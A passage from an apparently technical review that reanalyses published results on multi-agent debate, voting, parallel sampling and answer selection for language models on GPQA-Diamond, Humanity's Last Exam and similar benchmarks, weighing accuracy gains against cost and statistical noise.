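Luo used only 50 GPQA-Diamond questions. The single agent got 44 right, and the teams got 39, 37 and 36. By the coin-toss test described earlier, the single agent's five-question lead over the three-agent team can't be significant. Its eight-question lead over the fifteen-agent team is significant only if there were at most 12 questions that one got right and the other got wrong.

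The single-answer scores are a bigger problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 6% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among the ten options would give about 10%. It also scored zero on AIME, although *HeavySkill* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 93.3% on the 2025 AIME for the same model in its thinking mode. Luo limited each response to 2,048 tokens, so many answers probably stopped before reaching a conclusion or ended in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

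Later rounds would then help mainly by letting agents finish. On AIME, at least one of the three agents was right on 30% of the problems in the first round, but the average agent was right on 62.2% in the second. Most of the correct second-round answers can't have been copied, because no agent had given them in the first round.

The average accuracy of individual agents on GPQA-Diamond also changes the picture.

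| Agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 74.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 56.0% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 62.4% | 75.2% | 79.6% |
| 15 | 64.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |

After two rounds, the agents in the team of fifteen were the most accurate and the single agent was the least accurate. In the third round, the single agent answered seven more questions correctly, while the large team's accuracy fell by more than eight points. Luo suggests that the agents discarded right answers after reading conflicting ones. The token limit may also have contributed, as it may have in Choi and colleagues' debates.

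The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about giving a large team a third round under a tight limit, but it is weak evidence that extra agents lower accuracy on science questions in general. In the study of 23 open models, which used all 198 questions and corrected its token limits, three debating agents beat a single answer by 5.2 points.

### Coverage and guessing

Luo also reports that teams of five and fifteen had full coverage of the GPQA-Diamond questions in the first round. Random guessing alone can produce high coverage when each question has four options. Three guesses include the right answer 58% of the time, five 76% and fifteen 99%. Full coverage therefore doesn't show that choosing among the answers is the only remaining problem.

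Luo's three agents reached 94% coverage, although each was right only 56% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, coverage would be about 91.5%. Copies of one model normally share many of their errors, so this near-independence is another sign that many first-round failures were accidents caused by length or format. The agents' different skills may also have helped.

The *HeavySkill* results show that coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples, is a poor measure of ability. With 16 samples per question on GPQA-Diamond, coverage was 89.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs and 94.9% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5. A single answer was right 49.0% of the time for the Qwen model and 81.5% of the time for Claude 4.5.

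A method that picks one of its samples has an accuracy of

coverage × (chance of picking a right answer when there is one)

With a vote over the 16 samples, the second factor is 57% for the small model and 83% for Claude. Selection accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two models, and drawing more samples does not directly improve selection.

### Selection with and without a reliable check

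Extra attempts are worth much more when a program can score them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, studied 12 tasks of this kind, such as speeding up code for graphics processors and writing formal proofs. If one attempt scores *μ* on average with a standard deviation of *σ*, and scores follow a normal distribution, the best of *N* attempts scores roughly

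*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*)

when *N* is large. A small team costs more than one agent but raises *μ*, and running several teams keeps *N* above one. With 100 agents running on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks.

Even with a perfect scorer, a single team could be too large. A team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both, and lower than the best of ten teams of ten.

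GPQA questions have no such scorer, so the model has to judge its own answers. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five inexpensive reasoning models, each of which wrote three answers and then picked one. On programming problems, this lowered accuracy by 8.6 points compared with a single attempt. But the judging step had often returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available answer in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points at no extra cost.

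When both methods used the same fallback on mathematics, judging got 186 of 292 problems right and voting got 182. Voting cost 12% to 21% less because it needs no extra call. So a failed selection step can make extra samples appear to reduce accuracy, much as format errors did for AgentVerse.

### Decision rules in a debate

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven rules for settling on a team's answer. Three agents with expert personas discussed each question. Under four of the rules, they voted after three rounds. Under the other three, the discussion ended as soon as enough of them agreed. The GPQA results come from 250 questions, each run three times.

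| Rule | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain of thought | 29.9% | 45.9% |
| One vote each | 30.5% | 45.7% |
| Ranking the answers | 27.3% | 44.2% |
| Dividing points among the answers | 31.3% | 43.9% |
| Approving any number of answers | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Agreement of more than half | 32.3% | 43.7% |
| Agreement of more than two thirds | 30.7% | 46.6% |
| Unanimous agreement | 30.0% | 45.3% |

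Only approval voting with the 70B model clearly differs from the other rules. Agents tend to approve almost everything, which produces ties. On MMLU with the 8B model, 59% of approval votes ended without a decision. The other differences are small compared with the sampling error of about three points. The best rule for the 8B model scored below a single chain of thought with the 70B model.

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge questions such as GPQA. Excluding approval voting, consensus beat voting there by an average of 1.3 points with the 8B model and 0.6 with the 70B model. Consensus also led to shorter discussions, averaging 1.42 rounds compared with 3.38 for voting, which could explain its small lead. The reduction in rounds is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. With the 70B model, a single chain-of-thought call was about as accurate as consensus.

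The same study varied the numbers of agents and rounds, but only on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy rose slightly as the number of agents increased from one to ten. It fell gradually as the number of rounds increased from one to ten, except for an unexplained jump at the tenth round.

By default, the agents in this study speak in turn, and later speakers often only refine the first agent's answer. Having every agent draft its own answer first raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3 points on average. A stricter version, in which agents see only the solutions from the previous round, raised it by 7.4 points under the voting rules. An extra agent seems to help more if it answers before reading the others' answers.

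### Predicting which questions need a debate

If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could save compute and gain accuracy by using it only where it helps. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* tested whether disagreement among three votes can identify those questions. It compared a single answer, a three-sample vote and a seven-call debate, each with at most 960 generated tokens. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, and the main test used 300 multi-hop questions from MuSiQue.

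Always choosing a method that got the question right would have raised accuracy by about 14 points over the best single method. This is a coverage figure, so it overstates what a selector could achieve. Three runs of the same method would also solve different questions by luck, and no selector could predict which run would get lucky.

The next table shows how Llama's debates changed the vote's results.

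| The three votes | Questions | Vote right | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 18 | 17 |
| Two against one | 99 | 43 | 17 | 14 |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

Debate corrected about a quarter of the vote's wrong answers in every row, so disagreement didn't predict which wrong answers debate could fix. It mainly identified questions that the vote usually got wrong, where debate had few right answers to make wrong.

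Using debate only when all three votes differed raised accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral. These gains amount to four and five questions, and both confidence intervals include zero. The rule achieved 11% and 19% of the gain possible from always making the better choice between voting and debate. At the paper's prices, voting on every question and debating a quarter of them would still cost about a third less than debating all of them.

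Of the 47 questions that debate fixed, 17 (36%) had unanimous votes. The paper's abstract gives this share as 66%, but that figure (31 of 47) also includes two-against-one splits. Wrong answers with unanimous votes are the hardest to find because the votes show no disagreement.

Prompting Llama to reconsider its answers didn't identify the wrong ones either. The prompt asked for one reason the answer might be wrong, then for a decision to change or keep it. Llama changed its answer on all 127 questions where its answers had been unanimous, including the 66 it had right. The wording of the prompt may have made it more likely to change its answers.

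The rule would probably select fewer questions on GPQA-Diamond. Wrong answers can easily differ on MuSiQue because its answers are free text, but GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, and three random guesses among four options all differ only 37.5% of the time. A tempting wrong option also makes it more likely that all three answers will be the same wrong one.

### Parallel samples with stronger models

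*HeavySkill* provides the most direct evidence on GPQA-Diamond from models near the 2025 frontier. A model answers each question 8 or 16 times independently, then reads shortened versions of those answers in shuffled order and writes a new answer. It is instructed to evaluate the reasoning and not simply follow the majority. This is essentially a two-layer mixture-of-agents with one model in every position. The table shows the results with eight samples.

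| Model | One answer | Vote | New answer after reading | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 85.2% | 82.3% | 86.9% | 94.9% |
| GLM 4.6 | 82.9% | 79.8% | 85.2% | 93.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 82.1% | 80.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 82.3% | 84.6% | 93.4% |

Reading the samples improved every model's accuracy, by 2.6 points on average, and used nine calls instead of one. Five smaller models in the same study gained 2.9 points on average, so the benefit doesn't seem to disappear as models improve, at least up to this level.

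Going from 8 to 16 samples didn't add to the gain. The five models' average fell slightly, from 85.9% to 85.4% after reading and from 82.9% to 81.4% with a vote.

The vote's losses are hard to explain. With 16 samples, Kimi's vote got 159 questions right, while its average sample got about 169 right. That is possible only if nearly all of Kimi's samples were right on the questions the vote got right, and the correct answer narrowly lost the vote on most of the others. An error in counting the votes seems at least as likely, particularly since Komiyama and colleagues found that voting helped all six of their models. The comparison between reading and a single answer is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on the vote count.

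Wang, Guo and colleagues also examined when reading the samples helps, using the 7B model on 10,000 training problems. When fewer than half the samples were right, the model answered more than 500 problems correctly after reading them and still missed about 1,400. When more than half were right, it got only about 30 wrong. The model could therefore sometimes pick out a right answer that a vote would reject.

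### Parallel agents in commercial systems

The newest systems have little room to improve on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) introduces an "ultra" setting that coordinates four agents by default. This setting raised the flagship model's score from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, a web research test; from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks; and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, a security test. OpenAI reports a GPQA-Diamond score only for the single agent, 94.6%, and a two-point gain on that test would mean four more correct answers.

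Ultra uses more tokens, as OpenAI acknowledges, but finishes sooner. The model costs $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, so four agents that each did as much work as a single agent would cost four times as much, for a gain of two or three points.

Humanity's Last Exam is a better test for these systems. In OpenAI's September comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%. In MonoScale, enlarging the pool of specialist agents also improved scores on this exam, though the larger pools added tools and models.

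Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, reports that Google's Deep Think mode scored 41.0% on the exam without tools. Doshi credits "advanced parallel reasoning" that explores several hypotheses at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports 48.4% for a February 2026 version and 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, also without tools. With search and code, the February version scored 53.4% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.8%.

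Parallel reasoning probably does not account for all of the 10.9-point lead without tools. The newer Deep Think has a later version number than Gemini 3 Pro, and Google (2026) took Gemini 3 Pro's score from Scale AI's leaderboard but calculated Deep Think's itself. The December Deep Think has the same version number as Gemini 3 Pro, so its 3.5-point lead is likely a better estimate of the gain from parallel reasoning. Google launched that version through a monthly subscription, so the gain is hard to convert into a cost per question.

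In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested six models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it allowed up to 5 million tokens per attempt, compared with about 64,000 in typical evaluations. Accuracy kept improving well beyond the typical budget. Splitting a fixed budget among parallel attempts worked best on this exam and on HealthBench, a medical test, neither of which involves a lasting environment such as a computer terminal.

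Some of those gains depend on help that a real user couldn't provide. In one condition, the model could submit up to 999 times and was told whether each submission was correct. This feedback mattered a lot on Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers left out its multiple-choice questions, which a model with such feedback could solve by elimination.

Paying for a better model may also improve accuracy more than paying for extra answers. In the experiment by Yang, Li and colleagues, drawing three answers and judging them raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 76.7% to 86.7% on 60 mathematics problems, while the cost per problem rose from 5.1 to 17.6 cents. Claude Opus 5.5, whose tokens cost many times more, scored 95.0% with one answer per problem, at 10.3 cents each.

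### Small-model findings checked on strong models

Researchers have repeated only some of the small-model experiments with stronger models, and not always on science questions.

| Finding | Strongest models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voting adds a few points on GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 | Mixed, with doubts about the vote count |
| Most of the gain comes from the first few samples | GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 | No gain from 8 to 16 samples |
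| Writing a new answer after reading several beats a vote | GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 | Tie with GPT-5 at 8 samples, small leads otherwise |
| Debate roughly ties with voting on GPQA-Diamond | Open models with up to 109 billion parameters | Tie on average |
| AgentVerse has no clear lead on GPQA-Diamond | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B | No clear lead |
| Disagreement doesn't reveal which errors debate can fix | Models with 8 billion parameters | Not tested on science questions |
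| A better model beats more samples from a weaker one | Claude Opus 5.5 | Holds on mathematics |

The most important missing experiment would compare a debate or a recruited team on a current frontier model with independent samples that use the same amount of compute. GPQA-Diamond has too few questions, and models already answer too many of them correctly, for it to detect the difference. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions, which by the earlier estimate is enough to detect a three-point difference reliably.
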